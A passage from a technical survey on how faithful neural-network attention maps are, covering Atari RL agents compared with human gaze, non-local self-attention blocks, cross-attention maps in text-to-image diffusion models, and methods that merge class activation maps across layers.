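| Design | Breakout | Enduro | Ms. Pac-Man | Seaquest | Space Invaders |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse | 0.53 | 0.53 | 0.52 | 0.45 | 0.66 |
| Dense with sum-pooling | 0.70 | 0.58 | 0.61 | 0.69 | 0.42 |
| DAQN | 0.76 | 0.53 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.68 |
| RS-PPO | 0.65 | 0.55 | 0.63 | 0.63 | 0.68 |

No design was best overall. Dense beat Sparse in four of the five games on this measure but in only two on scanpath saliency, and Dense's results varied widely between training runs. The paper states that all models did better than chance, but its table contains two values below 0.5, and Dense scored below zero on scanpath saliency in Ms. Pac-Man and Space Invaders.

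The two measures differ most for Sparse in Enduro, a racing game. Its scanpath saliency there was 1.59, the best of any design, but its shuffled AUC was close to chance. This may be because of how the researchers drew the maps. A corner pixel lies in one receptive field and a central pixel in up to 25, so even uniform attention looks brightest in the middle of the screen, where people also tend to look. This overlap raises scanpath saliency, but shuffled AUC is designed to discount it.

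In *Machine versus Human Attention in Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks*, Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2020) made a larger comparison using maps computed after training. They blurred a small area of the screen, measured how much the agent's last internal layer changed, and repeated this across the screen. Over six games, the correlation between these maps and predicted human gaze rose from 0.170 before training to 0.320 after it. During training, this similarity to human gaze rose and fell with the game score, and the average correlation between the two was 0.81.

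Better agents' attention maps therefore match human gaze somewhat more closely, though a similarity of 0.320 is still weak. But similarity to human gaze was a poor guide to individual decisions. In Ms. Pac-Man and Seaquest, the maps were more human-like than usual just before the agent lost a life. In one frame, the map highlighted both Pac-Man and a nearby ghost, but the agent still ran into the ghost.

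Human gaze is an incomplete reference. Guo, Zhang and colleagues point out that people remember where things are and needn't keep looking at them. An agent without memory has to take everything from the current images, so its map may be faithful even if it highlights the number of lives left and the human map doesn't.

The gaze of a recent agent that chooses where to look differs even more plainly from that of people. *CR-Eyes* (2026) reports that people mostly looked at the centre of the screen, while the agent fixated on the upper-left point where its character appears. The agent had found the right object but still played badly.

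### Forcing attention into fewer cells

If a late map is too coarse, one option is to make the agent use fewer of its cells. Nikulin, Kosch and colleagues tried this at an AI safety research camp in May 2019. They argued that in a network with repeated downsampling, a small but diffuse attention mask effectively covers the whole input and so restricts nothing. In the standard network, for example, nine evenly spaced cells of the 7 × 7 grid, fewer than a fifth, together depend on every pixel of the image.

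They rebuilt the agent of Yang and colleagues and added a penalty to its training. The penalty is the entropy of the attention weights, treated as probabilities $p_i$ that add up to one:

$$H = -\sum_i p_i \ln p_i$$

Training then minimizes the usual loss plus $\lambda H$, where $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. On a 7 × 7 grid, the entropy $H$ is 3.89 if all cells have equal weight and zero if one cell has all the weight.

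With $\lambda = 0.0005$, the maps became visibly more concentrated, with a few clear peaks, and the agents learned as fast as before. BeamRider was again the exception, since no agent learned to play it, with or without the penalty. The researchers stopped training after 10 million frames, about when learning in that game usually begins.

The argument made by Nikulin, Kosch and colleagues also implies a weakness in the penalty. Entropy depends on how many cells share the weight, not on where they are. Nine equal weights have an entropy of 2.20, far below the maximum, but nine cells can cover the entire image. Even a single peak leaves a square of 36 × 36 pixels in which the important object could be anywhere. To narrow down the location, the researchers traced the strongest activations back from each peak through the earlier layers, a separate method with its own uncertainties.

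Later work also forces attention to be sparse. In *Spatial Attention Noise Masking for Causally Sufficient Interpretability*, Formby, Wang and Smith (2026) put a mask directly on the input of an image classifier, which avoids the coarse grid. They argue that the classification task alone would produce a mask that keeps the whole image, because more information never hurts the classifier. They also warn that training can satisfy a simple penalty on the size of the weights by dimming the whole mask evenly. Even dimming would not reduce an entropy penalty, because it leaves the proportions of the weights unchanged.

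In *Sparse Masked Attention Policies for Reliable Generalization* (2026), the maps from an agent with sparse attention stay on the agent's immediate surroundings, including in a task it had not seen in training. The maps from an agent with ordinary attention also highlight several enemies. The sparse maps are tidier, but the comparison uses only example frames.

### Attention before the overlapping convolutions

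Pham and Cangelosi, whose formula gives the displacement between an object and its place on an enlarged map, designed their agent to remove the cause of that displacement. Its first convolutions have kernels as wide as their strides, so every pixel belongs to exactly one cell. Trained softmax attention assigns weights to these cells before ordinary, overlapping convolutions process the result. The map therefore comes from cells that don't overlap, while the later convolutions can still mix information from neighbouring cells.

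The agent trained on 57 games for 50 million frames each. The table shows scores as a percentage of a human player's. The paper labels the larger figures medians and the smaller ones means. These labels are probably swapped, because a few games with very high scores usually pull the mean far above the median, so the table here reverses them.

| Agent | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|
| No attention | 922% | 140% |
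| Attention after overlapping convolutions | 955% | 146% |
| Non-overlapping convolutions only | 896% | 134% |
| Non-overlapping, then attention, then overlapping | 944% | 157% |

Using only non-overlapping convolutions slightly reduced the agents' performance, and adding overlapping convolutions after the attention made up for the loss. The differences are small, so the cleaner geometry probably had little effect on performance.

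The comparison with Mott and colleagues' agent is less convincing. On six games, the new agent had a median score of 1,550% and a mean of 1,970%, against 1,513% and 1,797% for the older agent. The older agent's figures match its published scores, so they come from a different training method and much longer training. Over all 57 games, the older agent's published median of 407% and mean of 1,649% are far higher than the new agent's.

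Pham and Cangelosi also found their maps clearer than those of the older agent. In Space Invaders, one of the older agent's maps was shifted to the top left of the enemies and another to the bottom left. The researchers report accurate maps in all 57 games, but they judged accuracy by eye and acknowledge that no standard measure exists. Some agents got stuck doing nothing and had blurred maps, so they ran the training several times for games such as Tennis and Montezuma's Revenge.

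Early attention probably works better in Atari games than in photographs because the objects are small and look different from one another, so a patch a few pixels wide may be enough to tell a ghost from a wall. But identical patches still get the same weight, so this kind of map cannot show an agent picking out one of several identical enemies, as human players often do.

### Testing the stories told about the maps

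It is easy to read a strategy into a sharp attention map of a game. In Breakout, a good player digs a tunnel through the bricks so the ball bounces around behind them. Nikulin and colleagues saw Dense's attention move to the end of a tunnel as soon as it was complete, and suggested that the agent regarded shooting through it as a good strategy.

Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019), in *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, collected 46 claims of this kind from 11 papers. Forty offered an explanation of the agent's behaviour, and only three of the 46 came with an experiment. Nine claims relied on trained attention, all from Nikulin and colleagues or Mott and colleagues, and none of these had been tested experimentally.

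They then tested the tunnel explanation on an agent of their own, using a version of Breakout they could modify. They moved the wall of bricks sideways. If the agent recognizes tunnels, its map should highlight the tunnel wherever it is. Instead, the highlight weakened when the tunnel moved left and strengthened when it moved right. The original map therefore depended on the tunnel's position, which makes it poor evidence that the agent aims at tunnels in general.

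In Amidar, a game similar to Pac-Man, the maps highlighted the displayed score almost as strongly as the player. Atrey and colleagues replaced the displayed score with random numbers, among other changes, and the agent played worse, usually because it died early. The display therefore did matter to the agent's play, as the map suggested, but the highlight on the score hardly changed when the agent played worse. Moving the enemies also had almost no effect on how strongly the map marked them, which contradicts the plausible hypothesis that the maps highlight enemies more as they come closer.

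These experiments used maps computed after training, so they do not refute the claims about trained attention. Mott and colleagues ran two tests on trained attention. In one, they set every weight below a tenth of the map's maximum to zero and let the agent keep playing. It kept 88% of its score in Breakout, 89% in Ms. Pac-Man and 98% in Space Invaders, and scored 116% in Seaquest. None of these scores differed from the original by more than about one margin of error, so the cells with low weights were mostly dispensable. This is good evidence about the cells, but each cell also carries information from its neighbours and from earlier frames.

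In the other test, they pasted an extra fish into the picture in Seaquest, at a place and time where none ever appears. The agent's attention moved to the fish, and the agent fired at it, turned away, and turned back to fire again because the fish was still there. This shows that the agent could respond to an object it attended to. It doesn't confirm the paper's more elaborate interpretations, such as the idea that the agent sets up "trip wires" to warn it of approaching bullets.

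Beylier, Selder and colleagues (2025), in *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, gave up fine detail and obtained a more useful prediction. They computed maps after training, added up the values over each object on the screen, and averaged the totals over 50 images. In Breakout, agents trained with two of the four learning methods had about 60% of the total on the bricks, and agents trained with the other two had about 20%. When the researchers recoloured the bricks, the first group's scores fell almost to zero, while the second group's hardly changed. Recolouring the score display and the wall, which none of the maps emphasized, had no measurable effect on any agent.

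## Self-attention and cross-attention inside convolutional networks

Self-attention produces a separate grid of weights for every position in the image, whereas most of the attention modules described so far produce one grid per image. The method comes from language models, where it assigns weights to all the words in a sentence for each word. *Non-local Neural Networks* (Wang, Girshick and colleagues, 2017) brought it into convolutional networks as the non-local block. A convolution mixes only neighbouring cells, so information needs many layers to cross an image, but a non-local block lets every cell draw on every other cell in one step.

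### One map for every position

The block starts from the list of channel values $x_i$ at each cell. It multiplies the list by three learned matrices, which gives three shorter lists called the query $q_i$, the key $k_i$ and the value $v_i$. To update cell $i$, the block takes the dot product of that cell's query with the key of every cell $j$. A softmax over all positions turns these scores into weights:

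$$\omega_{ij} = \frac{\exp(q_i \cdot k_j)}{\sum_m \exp(q_i \cdot k_m)}$$

The block then averages the values with these weights, multiplies the result by a fourth learned matrix $W_z$, and adds it to what the cell already held:

$$z_i = x_i + W_z \sum_j \omega_{ij}\, v_j$$

The term added at the end starts at zero in training, so a new block can be inserted into a trained network without disturbing it. As with CBAM in a ResNet, the cell's own values continue in full whatever the attention weights are. The map shows only where the added information came from, not how large the added term is.

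Self-attention over a 14 × 14 grid produces 196 maps, one for each query cell, and each map has 196 weights. A single published heatmap shows either the map for one query cell or an average over many, and averaging can hide the patterns in the individual maps. Suppose a grid has four cells, two showing a dog and two showing sky, and each cell splits its weight equally between the two cells of its own kind. Each of the four maps separates the dog from the sky, but their average is 0.25 everywhere.

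Wang, Girshick and colleagues worked mainly with video, where the block compares cells across frames as well as within them. They chose cells and drew arrows from each one to the 20 cells with the highest weights. In one clip, the arrows run from a ball in the first frame to the same ball in later frames.

"Non-local Neural Networks" also tested versions of the block without softmax. In a network that recognizes human actions, adding one block raised accuracy from 71.8% to 72.7% with softmax and to 72.9% with the plain scores divided by the number of positions. Although the plain scores worked just as well, the paper used softmax from then on because weights between 0 and 1 are easier to display. The plain scores can be negative and don't add up to a fixed total, so they would make a much messier heatmap.

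### Why the grids are coarse

With $N$ cells, there are $N^2$ weights. Halving the spacing between cells multiplies the number of cells by 4 and the number of weights by 16.

| Grid | Cells, and so maps | Weights in all the maps |
|---|---|---|
| 7 × 7 | 49 | 2,401 |
| 14 × 14 | 196 | 38,416 |
| 28 × 28 | 784 | 614,656 |
| 56 × 56 | 3,136 | 9,834,496 |

Self-attention takes far more computation on large grids than on small ones. In a ResNet-50, the 56 × 56 grid has 256 channels, and the usual self-attention block uses half as many for its queries, keys and values. Computing the scores and then the averages takes about 2.5 billion multiplications, roughly two thirds as many as the whole network takes without the block. On the 14 × 14 grid, which has 1,024 channels, the same two steps take about 39 million, or about 1%. Wang, Girshick and colleagues call the block lightweight when it is used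 on 14 × 14 or 7 × 7 grids.

To save more, they pool the keys and values before the comparison, which cuts the number of weights to a quarter. This makes the maps coarser than the layer they belong to. A 14 × 14 layer still has 196 queries, but each has a map of only 7 × 7 cells.

A very coarse grid seems to make the non-local block itself less useful. Accuracy on the action videos was between 72.7% and 72.9% with one block at the 56 × 56, 28 × 28 or 14 × 14 stage, and 72.3% with one at the 7 × 7 stage. The researchers suggested that a 7 × 7 grid has too few cells to give precise spatial information. The difference is small, but *Salient Positions based Attention Network for Image Classification* (Fang, Li and Li, 2021) also found the last stage the least useful place for the block. The photographs in that study were tiny, and the last grid had only 4 × 4 cells.

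### Nearly the same map for every query

The argument for self-attention was that each position gets its own weights. Cao, Xu and colleagues (2019) tested this in *GCNet*. They put one non-local block into the 14 × 14 stage of a ResNet-50 (the grid is larger for larger images) and trained the network to detect objects in everyday photographs from the COCO dataset. They picked six photographs at random and drew the attention maps for three query positions in each. The three maps for each photograph looked almost identical, even when one query was on an object and another on the background.

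To measure this, they computed the cosine distance between the maps of every pair of query positions:

$$d_{ij} = \frac{1-\cos(\omega_i, \omega_j)}{2}$$

The distance between two identical maps is 0. Softmax weights are never negative, so the distance is at most 0.5, when two maps have no highlighted cell in common. In the object detector, the average distance between the cells' inputs was 0.402, so the cells were very different. The average distance was 0.020 between their attention maps and 0.012 between the lists that the block added to the cells.

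The researchers then trained networks with a simplified block that computes one map and uses it for every position. The block scores each cell by taking the dot product of the cell's values and a single learned list of weights, which makes it a fixed detector like the learned score of Jetley and colleagues. The table compares the two blocks on three tasks. The ImageNet distances come from a longer version of the work, *Global Context Networks* (Cao, Xu and colleagues, 2020).

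| Task | Distance between inputs | Distance between maps | Score without a block | Score with a map per position | Score with one shared map |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Object detection (COCO, average precision) | 0.402 | 0.020 | 37.2 | 38.0 | 38.1 |
| Action recognition (Kinetics, % correct) | 0.358 | 0.004 | 74.94 | 75.95 | 75.76 |
| Image classification (ImageNet, % correct) | 0.301 | 0.115 | 76.88 | 77.20 | 77.28 |

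One shared map did about as well on every task and added very little computation. For the action videos, five ordinary blocks increased computation by half, while five simplified blocks increased it by less than 0.1%.

*Region-based Non-local Operation for Video Classification* (2020) also reports that non-local maps in video networks are almost the same for different positions. That casts doubt on the arrows between the balls, because if the maps in that network were as uniform as the ones Cao and colleagues measured, arrows from a cell on the wall would also have ended at the ball.

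*Global Context Networks* traces the uniformity through the steps of the block. In the object detector, the keys stayed almost as varied as the inputs, with an average distance of 0.332, but the distance between queries fell to 0.050. Training had made the queries nearly constant, and cells with the same query get the same map. In the action network, the queries and raw scores still differed (0.264 and 0.404), and only the maps were alike. The softmax may explain this, because adding a constant to all the scores doesn't change its output. For example, the scores 1, 2, 3 and −3, −2, −1 have a cosine distance of 0.86 but give the same weights.

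An exception is a network that labels every pixel of the Cityscapes street photographs. Its maps differed greatly between positions, with an average distance of 0.354. A network with one shared map was still about as accurate, which suggests that the differences contributed little to accuracy. However, the researchers trained that simplified network separately, so the original network may still have used its separate maps even though a network can do without them.

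Even the shared map may matter less than its heatmap suggests. When Cao and colleagues added their final design, which uses a shared map, to many blocks of the detector, average precision rose from 37.2 to 39.4. It still rose to 39.1 when they weighted every cell equally. Most of the gain therefore came from adding a summary of the whole image to each cell, and only 0.3 of the 2.2 points depended on which regions the map emphasized. On ImageNet, the map accounted for a larger share of the gain, 0.30 of 0.82 percentage points.

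### Whether the maps converge with depth

Fang and colleagues argued that the uniformity holds only in late layers. They put non-local blocks into an 18-layer ResNet trained on CIFAR photographs and examined the attention maps at each stage. The maps varied greatly between query positions on the 32 × 32 and 16 × 16 grids but were similar on the 8 × 8 and 4 × 4 grids. The early maps also had hot spots on edges and rich textures, including lettering in the background, as other early-layer maps do.

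This observation comes from a few pictures, and the averages in *Global Context Networks* follow a different pattern. From the 28 × 28 stage to the 7 × 7 stage (on images of 224 pixels), the distance between maps rose in the object detector, from 0.009 to 0.020 and 0.042. On ImageNet it rose from 0.041 to 0.115, then fell to 0.033. The two findings may still be compatible, because the varied maps came after at most nine convolutional layers, while the earliest maps that Cao and colleagues measured came after about twice as many. Comparing the maps for a few distant positions in the network at hand would be safer than assuming either pattern.

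If those maps agree, a single heatmap represents the block fairly and shows which regions contributed most to the summary that every cell receives. It cannot support a claim such as "the wheel attends to the headlights", since the sky attends to them just as much. If the maps differ, the heatmap describes one position and gives little information about the others. In either case, the map is not specific to a class, and a bright cell may be one that the network uses to store information about the whole image.

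### Words and places in image generators

Text-to-image generators have a form of attention in which one map per word is the natural unit. A diffusion model such as Stable Diffusion, released in 2022, starts from random noise and removes part of it at each of several dozen steps, guided by a written prompt. In its earlier versions, a convolutional U-Net predicts the noise to remove. The U-Net contains cross-attention layers, in which the queries come from the cells of the image but the keys and values come from the words of the prompt. For cell $i$ and word $j$, the weight is

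$$M_{ij} = \frac{\exp(q_i \cdot k_j/\sqrt{d})}{\sum_m \exp(q_i \cdot k_m/\sqrt{d})}$$

where $d$ is the length of the lists and the sum runs over all the words $m$. The map for the word "cat" consists of the weights $M_{ij}$ for that one word at every cell. The weights at one cell add up to one across the words, but a word's map has no fixed total. A bright cell means that "cat" won out over the other words there.

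On a 64 × 64 grid, self-attention needs 16.8 million weights. Cross-attention needs only about 315,000, because Stable Diffusion limits a prompt to 77 text units. *One-to-More* (2026) lists both kinds of attention in Stable Diffusion on grids of 64 × 64, 32 × 32, 16 × 16 and 8 × 8. For a picture 512 pixels wide, the cells of these grids are 8, 16, 32 and 64 pixels wide.

In a U-Net, unlike in a classifier, the coarsest maps come from the middle of the network and the fine maps come from both ends. Each layer also has several attention heads, which are copies of the mechanism with their own learned matrices and maps. Stable Diffusion 1.4 has 128 cross-attention heads in all, so one word has 3,840 maps over 30 steps. A single heatmap shows some combination of them.

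### Editing a picture through its maps

Hertz, Mokady and colleagues (2022), in *Prompt-to-Prompt Image Editing with Cross Attention Control*, kept the maps separate and averaged them only for display. They used Google's image generator Imagen, which generates a picture of 64 × 64 pixels and then enlarges it with two further models. They edited only the small picture, because it mostly determines the composition. The model that generates it has cross-attention to the text on grids of 32 × 32, 16 × 16 and 8 × 8.

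Their method copies the attention maps from one picture into the generation of another. They generated a picture of a lemon cake, changed the prompt to "pumpkin cake", and replaced the new maps with the old ones at each step. The new cake had the same shape and position as the old one. When they reused the random noise without copying the maps, they got a completely different picture. They also made a ball more or less fluffy by multiplying one word's map by a number between −2 and 2.

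These experiments change the maps and observe the result, so they are better evidence than a heatmap that happens to fit an object. They show that the maps help determine the layout, in one case too strongly. When the researchers changed "bicycle" to "car" but copied the maps at every step, the picture still showed a bicycle. The coarse grids also limited how precisely the researchers could edit, so they suggested adding cross-attention to finer layers.

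### Adding up all the grids

Tang, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *What the DAAM*, wanted one map per word and chose to merge everything. Their method, DAAM (diffusion attentive attribution maps), enlarges every map to the size of the picture by bicubic interpolation and adds them up over all heads $h$, layers $l$ and time steps $t$:

$$D_j(x,y) = \sum_{t,\,l,\,h} \tilde{M}^{(t,l,h)}_j(x,y)$$

Here $\tilde{M}$ is an enlarged map for word $j$. The outline consisted of the pixels whose values exceeded a set fraction of the map's maximum.

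Tang and colleagues tested the outlines on 200 pictures from Stable Diffusion 2.0, half from ordinary captions and half from captions with the nouns swapped at random. With the cut-off at 40%, the average overlap with hand-drawn outlines was 60.7% for the ordinary captions and 58.3% for the swapped ones. Marking the whole picture would have scored about 20%. Leaving out layers or time steps made the outlines worse, so both coarse and fine grids contributed. Fifty people rated the maps for other kinds of words, and typical ratings for verbs and adjectives were close to "good". Tang and colleagues say these ratings demonstrate plausibility.

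Two of their other experiments compare the maps with the generated pictures. When a prompt included two similar things, such as a giraffe and a zebra, the picture often contained only one of them. Pictures were correct more than 70% of the time when the two words' maps overlapped little, but at most 36% of the time when the maps overlapped heavily.

The other experiment concerns adjectives, whose maps often spread far beyond the noun. In "a rusty shovel sitting in a clean shed", the map for "rusty" covered much of the picture. When the researchers changed "rusty" to "wooden" and held the attention maps fixed, the shed turned wooden as well, so the map may well have been faithful even though it looks implausible. However, the model's text encoder mixes information between words, so the change could have reached the shed through the word "shed".

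### What later work found at each grid size

*SeeDiff* (2025) shows the same trade-off between fine and coarse maps in cross-attention. For the same object, the finer maps spread more evenly over the whole picture, while the coarser ones focused on the object but lost its structure. The paper uses 16 × 16 maps.

Self-attention maps from the same kind of generator remain useful on finer grids. *Unlocking Diffusion Hierarchies* (2026) uses them to divide street scenes into objects and measures the overlap with the correct regions. With a single grid size, the overlap was 14.7% at 8 × 8, 26.5% at 16 × 16, 27.6% at 32 × 32 and 26.9% at 64 × 64. Merging all sizes gave 27.8%, only 0.2 points more than the best single grid. The 8 × 8 grid is at a particular disadvantage because street scenes contain many small objects.

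*Learning cosmic web environments with diffusion models* (2026) examines a generator trained on maps of how matter is distributed in the universe. Several of its coarsest layers had noisier attention maps than the finer layers, which the paper attributes partly to the low resolution of the input. Layers in the upsampling half of the U-Net were also noisier than those in the downsampling half. The final map merges nine layers, chosen for how clearly they display known structures. This selection biases the final map towards looking plausible.

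### Problems with plain averages

Many researchers still enlarge all the maps to one size and average them, as *ELBO-T2IAlign* (2025) does. *Attention Dynamics in Diffusion Models* (2026) uses DAAM as its baseline and warns that the maps are not true outlines of objects. Two studies from 2026 suggest that averaging loses information unrelated to grid size.

Park, Ko and colleagues (2026), in *Selective Aggregation of Attention Maps Improves Diffusion-Based Visual Interpretation*, averaged the attention maps of only the 30 heads that respond most to animals. On 100 generated pictures of animals, the overlap with the animal's outline was 77.7%, against 75.4% for DAAM and 61.7% for the 30 least relevant heads. The gain over DAAM is fragile, because the method did worse than DAAM at every cut-off with 20 heads, and the researchers chose the number 30 on the same pictures. Their example of an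 ambiguous word is more persuasive. When asked for a mouse among office objects, the generator drew both the animal and the computer device. The animal heads highlighted only the animal, heads for electronics highlighted only the device, and DAAM highlighted both.

Meng, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Making Training-Free Diffusion Segmentors Scale with the Generative Power*, found a problem with the softmax over words. A special marker at the start of the prompt usually receives most of the weight, and its share varies across the image. The table gives invented weights for two cells in a picture of a cat on grass.

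| | Start marker | "cat" | "grass" | "grass" without the marker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cell on the cat's face | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.25 |
| Cell on the grass | 0.90 | 0.02 | 0.08 | 0.80 |

The raw map for "grass" is brighter on the cat than on the grass. Removing the marker and rescaling the remaining weights at each cell, as in the last column, corrects this. On a standard set of photographs, the correction alone raised the overlap with the correct regions from 44.3% to 52.6% for Stable Diffusion 1.5. The researchers also weighted each head by how much it contributed to its layer's output, and each layer by how closely its self-attention matched the similarities between the model's image features. All the changes together raised the overlap to 60.7%.

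Plain averages were also unreliable for newer generators. PixArt-Sigma, which uses a transformer instead of a U-Net, makes better pictures than Stable Diffusion 1.5, but its averaged maps scored only 45.2%, compared with 63.6% after the corrections. An averaged heatmap may therefore miss an object that the generator placed correctly, because of how the maps were combined.

*Diffusion Probe* (2026) uses cross-attention maps from the first few steps to predict how good the finished image will be. In Flux, another transformer, the map for a word usually settles quickly on one compact area. If the map stays scattered or keeps moving between steps, the object tends to come out badly, so a user can stop early and try again with different noise.

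## Combining layers to get sharper maps

In a classifier, a late map shows roughly where the evidence for a class is, and an early map shows fine outlines all over the image. Several methods combine the two. If a late map highlights a 32 × 32 pixel block and an early map marks every edge in the photograph, the edges inside the block are a reasonable guess at the shape of what the network detected there.

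The guess that a network's evidence follows the edges in a photograph can be wrong, because the edges are there whether or not the network used them. A dog has a clear outline even if the classifier recognizes it by its collar. A sharper map is a better explanation only if the added detail reflects what the network used.

### Taking the maximum, or enlarging the image

The simplest way to combine maps is to enlarge them all to the same size and add them up. With Grad-CAM, the sum also contains the scattered highlights from the early layers' maps.

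*Zoom-CAM* (Shi, Khademi and colleagues, 2020) computes a map from each of VGG-16's 13 convolutional layers, weighting every cell by its own gradient. It rescales each map to run from 0 to 1 and keeps the highest value at each location instead of averaging, which smoothed the maps too much. On ImageNet, the share of photographs in which the object was misclassified or wrongly located fell from 61.95% with Grad-CAM to 59.11% with Zoom-CAM. Both figures include the 31.87% of photographs that the network misclassified.

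Shi and colleagues wanted outlines for training other networks, so they aimed to cover the whole object, including parts that the classifier may have ignored. Taking the maximum across layers suits that aim, but it also keeps any bright edge, even if only one layer highlights it. The rescaling makes a layer with hardly any evidence for the class count as much as the others.

*CAMERAS*, by Jalwana, Akhtar and colleagues, uses only the last layer. The method enlarges the photograph in steps, from 224 pixels to about 1,000, and runs the network on every version. The last layer of a ResNet-50 produces a 7 × 7 grid from the original photograph and a 32 × 32 grid from one 1,000 pixels wide. The method then resizes the last layer's feature maps and gradients to the original image size, averages each over all the versions, and multiplies the two averages.

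The added detail comes from the network's response to an enlarged picture, in which each receptive field covers a smaller part of the dog. The method therefore skips any size at which the network's prediction changes. On a standard set of photographs with ResNet-50, the brightest point of the method's map lay on the right object in 94.2% of cases, compared with 90.4% for Grad-CAM. With VGG-16, the figures were 86.2% for the method and 86.6% for Grad-CAM. This test checks only one point per map, so it can't show whether the fine detail is right.

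### Refining from late to early

Englebert, Cornu and De Vleeschouwer (2022), in *Poly-CAM*, start with the last layer's map and sharpen it one stage at a time. Let $C_l$ be the class activation map of layer $l$, with negative values set to zero, and $P_{l+1}$ the refined map from the next layer. The refined map for layer $l$ is

$$P_l = \frac{C_l}{\text{local mean of } C_l}\cdot \text{enlarged } P_{l+1}$$

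The local mean covers the block of cells that corresponds to one cell of the later layer. Suppose that a late cell has the value 0.6 and covers four early cells with the values 4, 2, 1 and 1. Their mean is 2, so the refined values are 1.2, 0.6, 0.3 and 0.3, which still average 0.6. The early layer determines how the value is spread within the block but not how much the block gets. (Bilinear interpolation makes this only approximately true in practice.)

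Without the division, the maps covered only a few high-contrast features, such as eyes and beaks, and sometimes highlighted something outside the object, such as a diver next to a shark.

Englebert and colleagues weight the channels without gradients by masking the photograph with each feature map and measuring how the class probability changes. The full version does this twice per channel. The five layers it uses in VGG-16 have 1,472 channels, so one attention map takes nearly 3,000 runs of the network.

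To score the maps, they restored the pixels of a blurred photograph in the order given by the map and averaged the class probability along the way. They then blurred the pixels of the original photograph in the same order and subtracted the average probability from that run. Combining all five layers raised the score from 0.42 to 0.46 in VGG-16 and from 0.33 to 0.39 in ResNet-50. In ResNet-50, however, a single map from the 14 × 14 stage, one stage before the last, also scored 0.39. In VGG-16, every single map from an earlier stage scored below the last one, so combining the layers did help there.

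Qiu, Jin and Zhang (2023), in *Empowering CAM-Based Methods with Capability to Generate Fine-Grained and High-Faithfulness Explanations*, get the detail from the network's own weights. Their method, FG-CAM, first gives every value in the last layer an importance for the class. It then divides the importance $I_j$ of each later value among the earlier values $x_i$ that produced it:

$$I_i = \sum_j \frac{w^+_{ij}\,x_i}{\sum_m w^+_{mj}\,x_m}\, I_j$$

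Here $w^+_{ij}$ is the weight connecting the two values, or zero if that weight is negative. If a later value has an importance of 9 and two earlier values contributed 4 and 2 to it, they receive 6 and 3.

Qiu and colleagues used a test like that of Lee and colleagues, blurring the half of each photograph with the lowest map values. The table shows the average fall in class probability for a VGG-16; a smaller fall is better.

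| Grid | Grad-CAM | LayerCAM | FG-CAM |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 × 14 | 44.53% | 24.25% | 18.69% |
| 28 × 28 | 72.89% | 27.32% | 19.55% |
| 56 × 56 | 83.80% | 30.76% | 19.65% |

FG-CAM's maps stay about equally good as the grid gets finer, which is a clear advantage over the other two methods. But although a 56 × 56 map has 16 times as many cells as a 14 × 14 map, the extra cells did not help find the pixels that mattered on this test.

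FG-CAM's detail follows the network's computation more closely than Poly-CAM's, but some of it may still come from edges. A cell's share grows with its value, and cells in early layers have high values at strong edges. The rule also ignores negative weights, so an edge that counted against the class receives no negative share.

### Multiplying the maps

Domeniconi and colleagues use a simpler rule in RefineCAM, their method from 2026. They compute a class activation map $L_{l'}$ at several layers, enlarge all the maps to the size of the image by bilinear interpolation, and multiply them pixel by pixel:

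$$R_l = \prod_{l' \ge l} L_{l'}$$

The product includes the chosen layer $l$ and all later layers in the set. The method then rescales the product to run from 0 to 1. The table shows invented values for four pixels in a photograph of a dog in front of a fence, with the average and maximum for comparison.

| | Dog's head | Dog's tail | Fence | Sky |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early map | 0.8 | 0.8 | 1.0 | 0.1 |
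| Middle map | 1.0 | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| Late map | 1.0 | 0.0 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Average | 0.93 | 0.57 | 0.47 | 0.10 |
| Maximum | 1.0 | 0.9 | 1.0 | 0.1 |
| Product, rescaled | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.04 | 0.00 |

Multiplying the maps almost removes the fence, while averaging them or taking their maximum keeps it. Multiplying also removes the tail, even though two of the three layers highlighted it. If the network relied on the tail, the combined map would not show it. Domeniconi and colleagues acknowledge that their method cannot recover a region that the original maps omit.

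RefineCAM is nearly the same as Poly-CAM without the division by the local mean, which is the version whose maps shrank to eyes and beaks. Englebert and colleagues compared the two versions of Poly-CAM only in sample pictures, but Domeniconi and colleagues scored their own maps on 1,000 ImageNet photographs with their ARCC score, which combines compactness, consistency and the effect of altering pixels. The table shows averages and standard deviations for two kinds of class activation map at the shallowest stage of four networks. Swin-Tiny is a vision transformer, which cuts the image into patches and uses self-attention instead of convolutions.

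| Network | Grad-CAM++ | Grad-CAM++ with RefineCAM | LayerCAM | LayerCAM with RefineCAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG11 | .22 ± .31 | .27 ± .36 | .28 ± .36 | .29 ± .37 |
| ResNet18 | .37 ± .29 | .51 ± .31 | .52 ± .30 | .55 ± .31 |
| ConvNeXt-Tiny | .47 ± .32 | .65 ± .30 | .58 ± .28 | .64 ± .25 |
| Swin-Tiny | .15 ± .22 | .07 ± .18 | .30 ± .28 | .27 ± .30 |

With a standard deviation of about .3 across 1,000 photographs, each average is uncertain by only about .01, so the rise from .37 to .51 on ResNet18 is not due to chance. But the spread between photographs is about twice the gain, so for any one photograph the refined map may well be worse than the original.

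The gains also depend on which kind of map is combined. On ResNet18, LayerCAM scored .52 without combining layers, slightly more than Grad-CAM++ did with RefineCAM. Much of the benefit of multiplying maps may therefore come from correcting errors caused by giving each channel a single weight. Across the five kinds of class activation map tested, RefineCAM raised the score in 12 of 15 cases on the three convolutional networks but in only one of five on Swin-Tiny. One bad map can ruin the product, which may explain the Swin-Tiny result.

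All the comparisons start from the shallowest stage's noisy map, which few people use. They show that later maps can reduce the noise in an early one, but not that the result is more faithful than the ordinary map from the last layer.

Domeniconi and colleagues also tried the geometric mean, which is the $N$th root of the product of $N$ maps. For Grad-CAM++ on 100 photographs, its ARCC score was .57, compared with .63 for the product. They suggest that multiplication filters noise better because it works more like a logical "and". But taking a root doesn't change the order of the pixels, and the part of ARCC that alters pixels depends only on their order. The product's advantage must come from the other two parts, compactness and consistency, so it isn't evidence that the product finds the important pixels better.

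### Training a separate network to combine the layers

*TAME* (Ntrougkas, Gkalelis and Mezaris, 2023) learns how to combine the layers. It attaches a small network to three of the later layers of a trained, frozen classifier. This network enlarges the feature maps to one size, mixes their channels and produces one map for each of the 1,000 classes. The paper calls the network an attention mechanism, but the classifier never uses the network's weights, so the maps belong with those computed after a classifier has been trained.

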